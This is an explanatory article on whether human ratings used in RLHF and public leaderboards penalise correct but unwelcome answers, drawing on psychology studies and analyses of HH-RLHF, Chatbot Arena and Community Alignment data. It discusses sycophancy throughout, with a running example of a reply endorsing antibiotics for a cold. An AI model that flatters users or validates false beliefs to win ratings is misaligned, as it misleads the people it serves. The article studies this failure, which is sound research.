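# Bias in human ratings of AI answers against correct but unwelcome ones

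## How people's ratings of AI answers are collected, and what would count as bias

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Developers first train a model on a huge body of writing, then train it further on people's opinions of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better, and the developer gathers many thousands of these picks. Public websites collect similar picks to rank competing models.

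Both uses depend on raters, meaning anyone whose judgement of an AI answer is recorded, such as a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user. A correct answer may contradict a rater's opinions or require knowledge the rater lacks. If raters tend to rate such answers lower, training on their choices could push assistants toward sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising a user who needs correction or qualification. The evidence that raters do this is mixed, partly because several different causes would produce the same pattern of choices.

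Suppose a user with a heavy cold tells an assistant that they will ask their doctor for antibiotics to kill the virus. Antibiotics act on bacteria, not on the viruses that cause colds. A rater has to choose between two replies. One says that antibiotics won't help but rest and fluids might. The other endorses the plan and wishes the user a quick recovery. The first reply is an unwelcome answer, meaning a correct answer that contradicts a belief or self-assessment of the person rating it or the person who asked.

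### From a choice to a score

When a rater picks one of two answers to the same prompt (the user's message) as better, the developer stores that choice as a preference label. The label usually does not include the rater's reason. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" and not a direct measurement of quality.

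Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert points out in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Developers also resort to comparisons when no program can check the answer, as one can with a sum or a piece of code. The antibiotics exchange is a mixed case because there is a correct answer, but the rater judges correctness, tone and usefulness together in a single choice.

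People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers first use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare, and the reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts.

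The usual bridge between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Each answer's chance of being chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and as the gap widens, the higher-scoring answer's chance approaches 100%. The formula can also be inverted to get the gap from a win rate P, as ln(P / (1 − P)). If 55% of raters choose the reply that endorses antibiotics, its score should be ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, above the correction's. A 75% win rate would give a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10.

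Training the reward model means adjusting it until its score gaps fit the labels as well as they can. For each label, Ouyang and colleagues penalise the model by −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the curve in the formula above and r_w and r_l are the scores of the winning and losing answers. The penalty is small when the winner already scores well above the loser. A reward model that fitted our 55% exactly would therefore score bad medical advice 0.20 higher than good advice. The mistake can't be detected from the formula, because the gap accurately reflects what raters chose. The next stage of training steers the assistant toward answers with high scores.

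Public rankings apply the same formula to whole models instead of single answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known ranking site, now called Arena. Each vote counts as a win for one of two models, and the site ranks the models by their fitted scores.

### Who judges, and whose question it is

On Arena, users rate answers to their own prompts. They type whatever they like and see answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the four buttons they can then press: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Companies also collect judgements from users inside their products. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side, and many services have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Research projects sometimes copy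 this arrangement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants talked to models about topics they chose and scored the replies, and each score is linked to the participant's survey profile.

Here the person with the cold judges the answer. The correction contradicts their belief about their own illness and may make them feel a bit foolish.

Other developers pay people to play the user. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this to collect HH-RLHF, a widely studied set of labels. Workers wrote messages asking for help with any text-based task, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one before continuing. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect much fact-checking, and noticed that workers often preferred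 replies with web links that didn't work. A worker who brings up antibiotics might really believe that they cure colds, or might have invented both the situation and the belief to fill a turn. In the second case, a correction doesn't contradict the worker's own view.

The InstructGPT raters were about 40 contractors who mostly judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, with instructions to infer what the customer wanted. A contractor's own mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds, could affect a rating. So could a guess that the customer would rather hear something encouraging, even if the contractor knows better. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading of a prompt can differ from what its writer meant.

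Some real collections mix these arrangements. The first InstructGPT models were trained on prompts that the contractors had written themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment collection, in which 3,603 paid annotators in five countries chose among four answers, sometimes to a preset prompt and sometimes to one of their own. It is also hard to find out what companies do now. Lambert calls this data collection the most opaque part of the training pipeline, and the two detailed accounts above date from 2022.

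In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish two reasons a rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user. The rater may side with the user because agreement feels supportive or saves face, even without sharing the user's view. Or the rater may side with their own view, which favors the agreeing answer when rater and user share the same mistake. In author-coupled rating, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so they presumably share the mistake whenever it is sincere. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that author-coupled rating therefore produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does. There is a reason to expect a weaker effect with paid workers than with real users: a paid worker who writes about an invented cold may not believe the mistake in the prompt.

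### Contradicting a belief, or exceeding what the rater knows

In the cases so far, a correct answer risks a low rating because someone believes the opposite. Raters may also mark down correct answers that they cannot check or fully follow, but that is a separate hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

Suppose the user accepts the correction and asks why antibiotics don't work on viruses. A correct reply might explain that penicillin blocks the enzymes bacteria use to build their cell walls, and that viruses have no cell wall. A wrong reply might claim that viruses are too small for the drug to catch. Most people have no opinion about bacterial cell walls, so the correct reply doesn't contradict their beliefs, but they can't tell whether it is true, and the wrong reply is easier to picture.

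If raters mark answers down for contradicting them, the penalty should depend on what they already believed. For example, only raters who think antibiotics cure colds should mark down an answer that corrects this belief. If raters mark answers down for being difficult, the penalty should depend on their expertise, whatever they believed beforehand. The two effects will often occur together, since someone who holds the misconception probably also lacks the biology to check the correction.

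*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well, and that they make mistakes even on easier ones because they lack time or attention. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to get harder as models pull further ahead of the people overseeing them. This leaves another gap in the hypothesis about difficulty, because raters who can't check an answer won't necessarily mark it down. They might guess, or they might reward whatever sounds most expert. *Open Problems* notes that confident wrong answers can draw more positive feedback. The hypothesis therefore also needs evidence on whether raters tend to mark answers they can't check up or down.

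Human ratings are noisy, which is different from being biased. Bai and colleagues found that their workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, while the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People are also somewhat inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

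Careless errors that fall equally on both sides cancel out as labels accumulate. Chance typically moves a true 50% by about 6 percentage points with 75 labels, but by only half a point with 10,000. A lean that many raters share does not cancel out, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Our 55% would be indistinguishable from chance in a study of 75 choices but clear in a collection of 10,000.

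### Not recognising the truth, and not liking it

Even if raters really do tend to rate the correction lower, there are two possible explanations. They may think the correction is false and mark it down as an error. Or they may recognize that it is true but still prefer the other reply, because the correction felt cold or because it is unpleasant to hear that one's plan is pointless.

Chen and colleagues model a vote as a comparison of perceived quality, which depends partly on how closely the voter looks. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes a related idea further and proposes interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes the AI did, rather than what it actually did. On that reading, a rater who fails to recognise the truth is still trying to vote for it but picks the wrong answer.

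A preference label doesn't show whether a rater thought the correction was wrong or just disliked it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a rater's score for a reply is the probability they give to its being correct, minus a penalty if they dislike it. One group gives the agreeing reply an 80% chance of being correct and the correction 20%, and dislikes neither. The agreeing reply leads by 0.6, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it wins about 65% of the time. A second group knows more biology and gives the correction 90% and the agreeing reply 10%, but dislikes the correction's manner and subtracts 1.4 from its score. The agreeing reply again leads by 0.6 and wins about 65% of the time. A reward model would learn the same thing from both groups, although adding a link to a good medical source might correct the first group's mistake and would do little to change the second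 group's ratings.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who takes it to mean supportive and picks the friendlier reply may have answered the question as they understood it. This is arguably not bias in the rater, but a model trained on the label still ends up endorsing antibiotics for a cold.

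### What a sound test needs

Ratings are biased against unwelcome answers if raters choose a correct answer less often because it is unwelcome, all else being equal, and enough raters do this that the effect remains after their ratings are averaged. Counting how often raters choose the agreeing answer is not enough to test for this bias.

Testing for this bias requires a claim with a settled answer, because agreeing with a user is often right, as when the user writes that antibiotics don't work on colds. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, an answer's failure to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Their seven labels for users' claims separate refuted claims from contested ones, matters of faith or value, and personal experiences that no outsider can verify. On some subjects, even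 specialists' ratings don't provide a standard to judge answers against. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental health experts rating AI answers disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On one factor, the handling of boundaries, their agreement was 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

It also needs a measure of what each rater believes about the claim, preferably taken before they see the answers, since a good correction may change their mind. A background profile like PRISM's is at best a rough guide to someone's views on antibiotics, but raters can easily be asked directly. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasive writing, annotators marked whether they agreed with each message and separately chose the one more likely to change someone's mind. Raters here could likewise be asked which reply they prefer and which they think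 is correct. This would identify raters who recognised the correction as true but liked the agreeing reply better.

Finally, the two answers have to match in tone, length and general quality, because style alone can decide which one people prefer. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) found that participants agreed about equally often with individual comments from a human and an AI annotator, but 43.9% preferred the AI overall and 23.4% the human. The paper attributes this gap to style and structure. Corrections tend to be longer and more hedged than agreement, so researchers who don't match the answers could mistake a dislike of long answers for a dislike of contradiction. Tone can't be matched completely, though, since some of a correction's coldness comes from telling people they are wrong.

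The useful comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer to a prompt containing a false belief agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. A researcher can show the same pair to people who believe antibiotics work on colds and to people who don't. If those who know better prefer the correction 70% of the time and believers prefer it 45% of the time, the wording cannot explain the difference, because both groups read the same words. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the correction's lead drops from 0.85 to −0.20. Believers may also differ from the rest in education or patience, so a careful researcher would repeat the comparison over many topics, with each rater right about some and wrong about others.

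Public collections of labels rarely allow any of this. They typically hold the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. Someone can work out later which answer was correct, but usually not what the rater believed at the time.

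## What psychology shows about judging unwelcome or difficult material

Psychologists often ask people what they believe before having them judge something that agrees or disagrees with it. Collectors of preference labels rarely do this. Most of the psychological research concerns research reports and teaching, so it gives reasons to expect a bias in ratings of AI answers but can't show that there is one.

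### Rating evidence for and against one's own view

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which result so that neither conclusion always had the better design.

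Students then rated how well the researchers had done each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave −2.1 and −0.3, so they rated both negatively but still preferred the one they agreed with. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation.

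Later studies have supported the finding. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation when people judged essays on two controversial issues. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people online. Supporters rated the quality of the study they agreed with 3.2 points higher, and opponents 2.8 points higher, compared with 3.1 and 1.8 in the original.

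Critics have a good case against Lord and colleagues' other conclusion, that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart. Every student in the 1979 experiment saw both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that real polarization happens but is infrequent. This matters for AI ratings because people can apparently learn from something and still give it a low mark. For example, a rater might vote against a correction and still come away a little less sure about antibiotics.

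Scientific training doesn't seem to remove the effect. For *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics and asked them to evaluate a made-up experiment on extrasensory perception. Each version of the report described either careful or sloppy methods and either positive or negative results. According to a summary of the paper, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics replied, or a little over 110 people. Both groups gave better ratings to experiments whose results matched their beliefs. The skeptics showed somewhat more of this bias than the parapsychologists, but the difference was only marginally significant. With so few replies, it is hard to say how well the respondents represent their colleagues.

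*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments on political bias and found a moderate average correlation of 0.245 between how welcome information was and how favourably people judged it. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

People tend to find arguments more convincing when they already agree with the conclusion, a tendency Edwards and Smith (1996) call the prior belief effect. The usual explanation, which goes back to Lord and colleagues, is that people accept evidence that supports their beliefs at face value and look for flaws in the rest. The flaws they find may well be real, but they would have found flaws in the supporting evidence too if they had looked.

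### When it is reasonable to doubt a surprising claim

It can be reasonable to mark down a surprising claim. If a thermometer shows 45 °C on a winter morning, it makes sense to conclude that the thermometer is broken.

Suppose, for example, that a rater is 95% sure that antibiotics cure colds, and thinks assistants get this sort of question right 90% of the time. The assistant says antibiotics won't help. The odds in favour of the rater's belief start at 19 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, divides those odds by 9, because the assistant is nine times as likely to give this answer if the belief is false as if it is true. That leaves odds of about 2 to 1, so the rater should give the correction only a 32% chance of being right. A rater who started with no view either way should give it 90%.

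A rater can reason well and still give a correct answer a low rating. The label is still wrong, because it rests on the rater's mistaken 95% confidence. Good reasoning leads to a reliable label only if the rater's confidence is well founded, as when a pharmacist doubts an answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold.

The defence also fails when people count the same disagreement twice. Suppose three independent sources, each 90% reliable, all tell our rater that antibiotics don't work on colds. The odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 1 to 38, so the rater's confidence that they do work should drop from 95% to under 3%. Now suppose that before updating, the rater decides each source must be only 60% reliable because its claim seems so obviously wrong. Each source now divides the odds by 1.5 instead of 9, and the rater is still 85% sure after hearing all three. The rater has used the prior belief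 twice, once to set the starting odds and once to discount the evidence, and a person who reasons this way can remain wrong for a very long time.

Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, argues that a surprising result might reasonably make someone suspect a hidden error, but is no reason to judge a visible sample size as smaller. Some critics, including the psychologists Baron and Jost, reply that a person who is confident enough in a belief may rationally rate contrary evidence as lower in quality. Celniker answers that this reasoning works at most when the truth is already known, and that when there is any real uncertainty, it leads people to dismiss the evidence that could correct a mistake.

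In one of Celniker's experiments, 466 people read about a study comparing murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring US states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. Half rated the study's methods before learning its result, and half afterwards. Every participant learned the same result, that the death penalty deters violent crime.

Support for the death penalty made no difference to the ratings of people who judged the methods before learning the result. Among those who already knew the result, each extra point of support on a seven-point scale went with a rating 0.26 points higher, also on a seven-point scale. That amounts to a gap of about 1.6 points between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters, for the same methods. The rational defence does not easily explain this gap, since the questions were about specifics such as the sample size.

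In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) report four experiments with 4,010 people in total. What people wanted to be true and what they expected to be true each independently biased their ratings of results. The bias showed up mostly as harsher ratings of unwelcome results, not as generous ratings of welcome ones. A rater who rejects a correction may therefore be doing so both because they think it is false and because they want it to be false.

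### Teaching that works but gets lower ratings

Students are a better guide than people with firm views on the death penalty to how raters treat answers they can't check. Students usually have no prior opinion about calculus, but they have to rate teaching in a subject they don't yet understand.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exams, and requires students to take later courses that build on the earlier ones. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each introductory calculus professor raised students' results in that course and, separately, the same students' results in later courses.

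Professors who scored higher on student results in the current course tended to score lower on results in later courses, and student ratings followed the current results. A professor whose average rating for "amount you learned in the course" was one point higher scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on current results and 0.47 lower on later ones. Carrell and West found this pattern in all six rating questions they report, although three of the six negative results were only weakly significant. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in student evaluations.

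Students gave higher ratings when they were doing well at the time, which they could observe. It is less clear whether they also marked professors down for difficulty. Carrell and West suggest that experienced professors may teach beyond the exam and give students a deeper understanding, but they also consider that students who had a weak first professor may work harder afterwards. Only the first explanation fits the hypothesis about difficult answers. The negative result also comes from calculus alone. In an earlier version of the paper that covers all subjects, Carrell and West say only that student evaluations are "poor predictors" of later achievement.

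*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to isolating effort. It compared polished physics lectures with active classes, where students worked on problems in groups between comments from the instructor. According to the Harvard Gazette, the researchers randomly assigned half the students to each kind of class, then swapped the groups for the next class. Both groups covered the same content. After each class, students took a 12-question test and rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a lot from this lecture". They scored higher after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures.

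Some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, according to interviews in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. A smooth explanation seems to make people feel they understand more than they do, while hard work feels like failing to understand. If the same thing happens with AI answers, raters would prefer an easy answer to a demanding correct one even when they have no opinion on the subject.

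Other studies give mixed support. In a survey for *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial that also swapped its groups, felt they learned more from active teaching. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. Boise State University also notes, in a summary of the Harvard work, that the physics students had little experience of active classes. They may partly have been reacting to the unfamiliar format. Either way, the penalty for difficulty probably depends on who is rating.

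### From studies and lectures to AI answers

Unlike a mixed pair of answers, the death penalty experiments had no right answer for people to find. Both studies were invented, and neither side had a systematically better design. A rater who can see which answer in a mixed pair is correct has a good reason to choose it.

Ditto's correlation of 0.245 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between ratings of welcome and unwelcome information. As a rough estimate, if a rater's private scores for two otherwise equal answers differed by that much on average, with independent noise in each, the one that agrees with the rater would win about 64% of the time, a lead of 0.57 on the Bradley-Terry scale. But if the answer that corrects the rater also looked half a standard deviation better on its merits, each answer would win half the time. So the size of the bias in AI ratings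 should depend heavily on how often raters can recognise the better answer, which the political experiments don't measure.

The stakes also differ, since Lord and colleagues chose students with strong convictions, and few people feel that way about antibiotics. But the bias may not require strong feelings. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people predicted a study's result before reading it, and those who predicted correctly rated its methods more highly. Some users also have a lot at stake, because they ask assistants about their own health, work or relationships. A paid worker judging a stranger's prompt usually has much less at stake. The worker also won't take a follow-on course, so has little reason to reward an answer for being useful later.

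Raters may spend only a minute or two on a pair of answers, while the students in 1979 read detailed methods and criticisms and wrote short essays. That extra time may have made the students more biased. After reading only the result of the study that found deterrence, opponents of the death penalty said they had moved 0.4 points towards supporting it. After reading the details, they said they had moved 0.9 points away. In Guess and Coppock's replication, opponents reported moving away after reading the result alone, and further away after reading the details. If hunting for flaws drives the effect, raters in a hurry might show less of it. But hurry probably worsens the bias against difficult answers, because raters have less time to follow them.

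An AI answer also has no human author. Students may hold a grudge against a demanding professor, and partisans may distrust researchers whose findings they dislike, but it is harder to take offence at a program. People may even trust a machine too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI systems, describes automation bias, the tendency to assume machine-generated answers are correct. This might soften the rejection of a single unwelcome answer, but it shouldn't help a correction in a side-by-side comparison, because the answer that agrees with the rater also comes from a machine.

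Showing answers side by side could reduce the bias or increase it. In most of the experiments above, people rated each item separately, whereas a rater comparing two answers can see exactly where they disagree. That may prompt the rater to think again about antibiotics, particularly if the correction explains what is wrong with the other reply. But the contrast may also make the more difficult answer seem even more difficult. Neither the death penalty studies nor the classroom studies show which happens more often, so finding out would require experiments with AI answers.

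## What stored preference data shows

Developers and researchers have stored hundreds of thousands of side-by-side choices between AI answers, so analysts can look for the bias without recruiting new raters. Some collections are large enough to reveal a bias of a percentage point or two. But the answers weren't written to differ only in whether they agree with the user, and analysts have to work out afterwards which answer agreed and whether it was right to agree.

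### Which features predict a rater's choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 random pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices. They asked GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from those features:

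P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A shows the feature more, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight that raters appear to give the feature. σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the sum in brackets takes the place of the gap between two scores. The fitting method was Bayesian logistic regression with a starting assumption that every weight is close to zero, which keeps weak effects from looking important.

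The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same collection, reached about 72%, so the formula's 23 features were enough to predict choices almost as well. No single feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers, all else being equal.

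Whether an agreeing answer beats a correction depends on how much raters reward truthfulness as well as matching beliefs. A feature that raises the probability that a reply is preferred from 50% to 56% has a weight of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Suppose matching the user's belief had that weight and truthfulness had a weight of 0.20, an invented figure. A reply that endorses antibiotics for a cold, sent to a user who believes they work, would gain 0.24 for matching and lose 0.20 for being untrue, so it would be preferred to a correction 51% of the time. With the two weights swapped, it would be preferred 49% of the time.

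The regression also doesn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved, because it gives matching the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Even preferring vegetarian recipes for a vegetarian would count as matching. Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs directly in a separate experiment with common misconceptions.

### Checking whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta built an AI grader to make that distinction. The grader first picks out the claims in the user's message and judges how well the evidence supports each one. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale, which runs from strongly challenging the claim at the bottom, through soft challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies and omissions, to implicit and then explicit validation at the top.

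A reply can count as implicit agreement if it treats a settled question as open. In one of the team's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply mentions various theories and calls the picture "complex and still debated".

The team sampled up to 50,000 conversations each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. Community Alignment's annotators chose one answer out of four, so the team compared the chosen answer with each of the others. The bottom row below shows the agreeability gap, which is how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less.

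| Result | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Both answers agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Agreeability gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

Ties pull all three gaps towards zero. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment (calculated from the table). On the Bradley-Terry scale, those are leads of about 0.36 for the first two and 0.10 for Community Alignment. Its many ties therefore don't fully explain why Community Alignment shows almost no gap.

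The gap also varied with what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
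| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own self | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. They think this weakens the simple explanation that people's choices teach models to flatter. They add that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters might favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

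Their conclusion about size seems fair, but the gaps on valid claims don't rule out bias, because a rater who liked agreement regardless of the facts would also prefer it when the user was right. The rows where the user was wrong or lacked support are more informative, and their results differ between the collections. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The moral category includes cases like that of a tenant who plans to ruin a landlord's ratings with reviews from several fake accounts after the landlord ignored black mould.

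Some of these figures may rest on just over 100 comparisons, the team's cutoff for reporting a slice. At that size, chance alone could move the gap by about 13 points either way. The team also classifies each conversation by its least valid claim, but Arena users made about 2.5 claims per conversation on average, so the gap for an "invalid" slice may partly reflect replies to other things the user said.

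The grader also judged how open the user seemed to disagreement, rating openness as low if the user sounded defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled. When the user's claim was valid, Arena's gap was +21.8 for users with low openness and +13.4 for users with high openness. When highly open users made invalid claims, the gap was −3.5, so they leaned towards the less agreeable answer. Arena's users judge answers to their own prompts, so the tone of a message is a rough clue to the rater's attitude. For invalid claims from highly open users, the gap was positive in HH-RLHF (+6.7) and Community Alignment (+4.1), where the person typing was often a paid worker.

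The potential harm from wrong agreement had no consistent effect on the gap. As that harm rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 in Arena, shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed near zero in Community Alignment.

The gap in Community Alignment also varies across subsets of the data. It stays near zero, at +0.7, when the data is restricted to English. But among US annotators, it was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and only +3.4 on valid ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the team's overall conclusion. The gap on invalid claims is barely distinguishable from chance, because it comes from just 375 comparisons based on about 125 choices. On contested claims about themselves, the same annotators showed a gap in the opposite direction, at −14.2.

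### When only one answer was at fault

An appendix to the Meta study comes closer to showing whether raters mark down corrections. The grader flagged answers that agreed inappropriately and, separately, answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. The win rates below are calculated from the appendix tables, using only pairs in which only one answer had the flag. The figures in brackets are the shares of all comparisons that the flagged answer won and lost.

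| Win rate of the flagged answer | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one answer agreed inappropriately | 55% (10.9 against 8.8) | 58% (8.8 against 6.4) | 50% (6.6 against 6.5) |
| Only one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim | 26% (2.2 against 6.3) | 41% (5.9 against 8.5) | 39% (1.1 against 1.7) |

The 55% figure for Arena is based on about 2,500 pairs, and the 58% figure for HH-RLHF on about 2,700. With samples this size, chance would typically shift either figure by only about one percentage point. In Community Alignment, raters showed no preference either way, which is still a poor result if the aim is to reward correction.

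Comparing the two rows helps separate a preference for agreement from a preference for correctness. If raters cared only about correctness, the flagged answer would lose in both rows. If they cared only about agreement, they would choose the answer that agreed inappropriately as often as they rejected the one that challenged wrongfully. HH-RLHF looks much like the second case. Its raters chose the more agreeable answer about 58% of the time when agreement was wrong and 59% when it was right. Arena's voters did so 55% and 74% of the time, so they seem to have noticed whether agreement was right or wrong.

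A rough calculation separates the lead an answer gets for agreeing (a) from the lead it gets for being right (t), both on the Bradley-Terry scale. An answer that wrongly agrees leads by a − t, and one that rightly avoids challenging a valid claim leads by a + t. In Arena, those leads are 0.21 and 1.05, so a = 0.63 and t = 0.42. In HH-RLHF, the lead is 0.34 for agreeing and 0.02 for being right. In Community Alignment, the two are about equal, at 0.23 and 0.21.

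This assumes that each effect is the same size in both kinds of pair, which may well be false. It also includes in *a* the effects of everything that tends to accompany agreement. For instance, a reply that wrongly challenges a user may also be preachy or refuse to help, and raters may be rating it lower for that.

Raters could choose between inappropriate agreement and something better in only a minority of pairs. In the Arena and HH-RLHF pairs that the team used to check its graders, the main grader flagged 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement. If it had flagged the two answers in a pair independently, about 49% of pairs would have had exactly one flag, but only 20% did in Arena and 15% in HH-RLHF. When one answer let a mistaken claim pass, the other usually did too, and a choice between two such answers doesn't show how raters respond to corrections.

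### Agreement, warmth and directness

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish what a preference dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. If both answers in every pair share a trait, the raters' choices can't show what they think of it, however many labels are collected. When two answers differ in several ways, any of those differences could be the rater's reason for choosing one.

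To find those differences without guessing them in advance, the team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the difference from 32 features, using about four for each pair. They used an AI model to describe each feature in words, then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's win rate, holding length constant.

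In HH-RLHF, the win rate was 14 points lower for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and 7 points higher for answers that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions. Arena's voters disliked refusals (−31 points) and cautious, noncommittal framing (−21 points).

These results suggest another explanation for the gaps the Meta study found. Its seven-step scale puts clarifying questions and neutral replies below validation, so an answer that dodges the question scores as less agreeable than one that accepts the user's claim and helps. Some of the HH-RLHF gap could therefore come from raters' impatience with evasive answers, which would be a much more reasonable preference than a dislike of contradiction.

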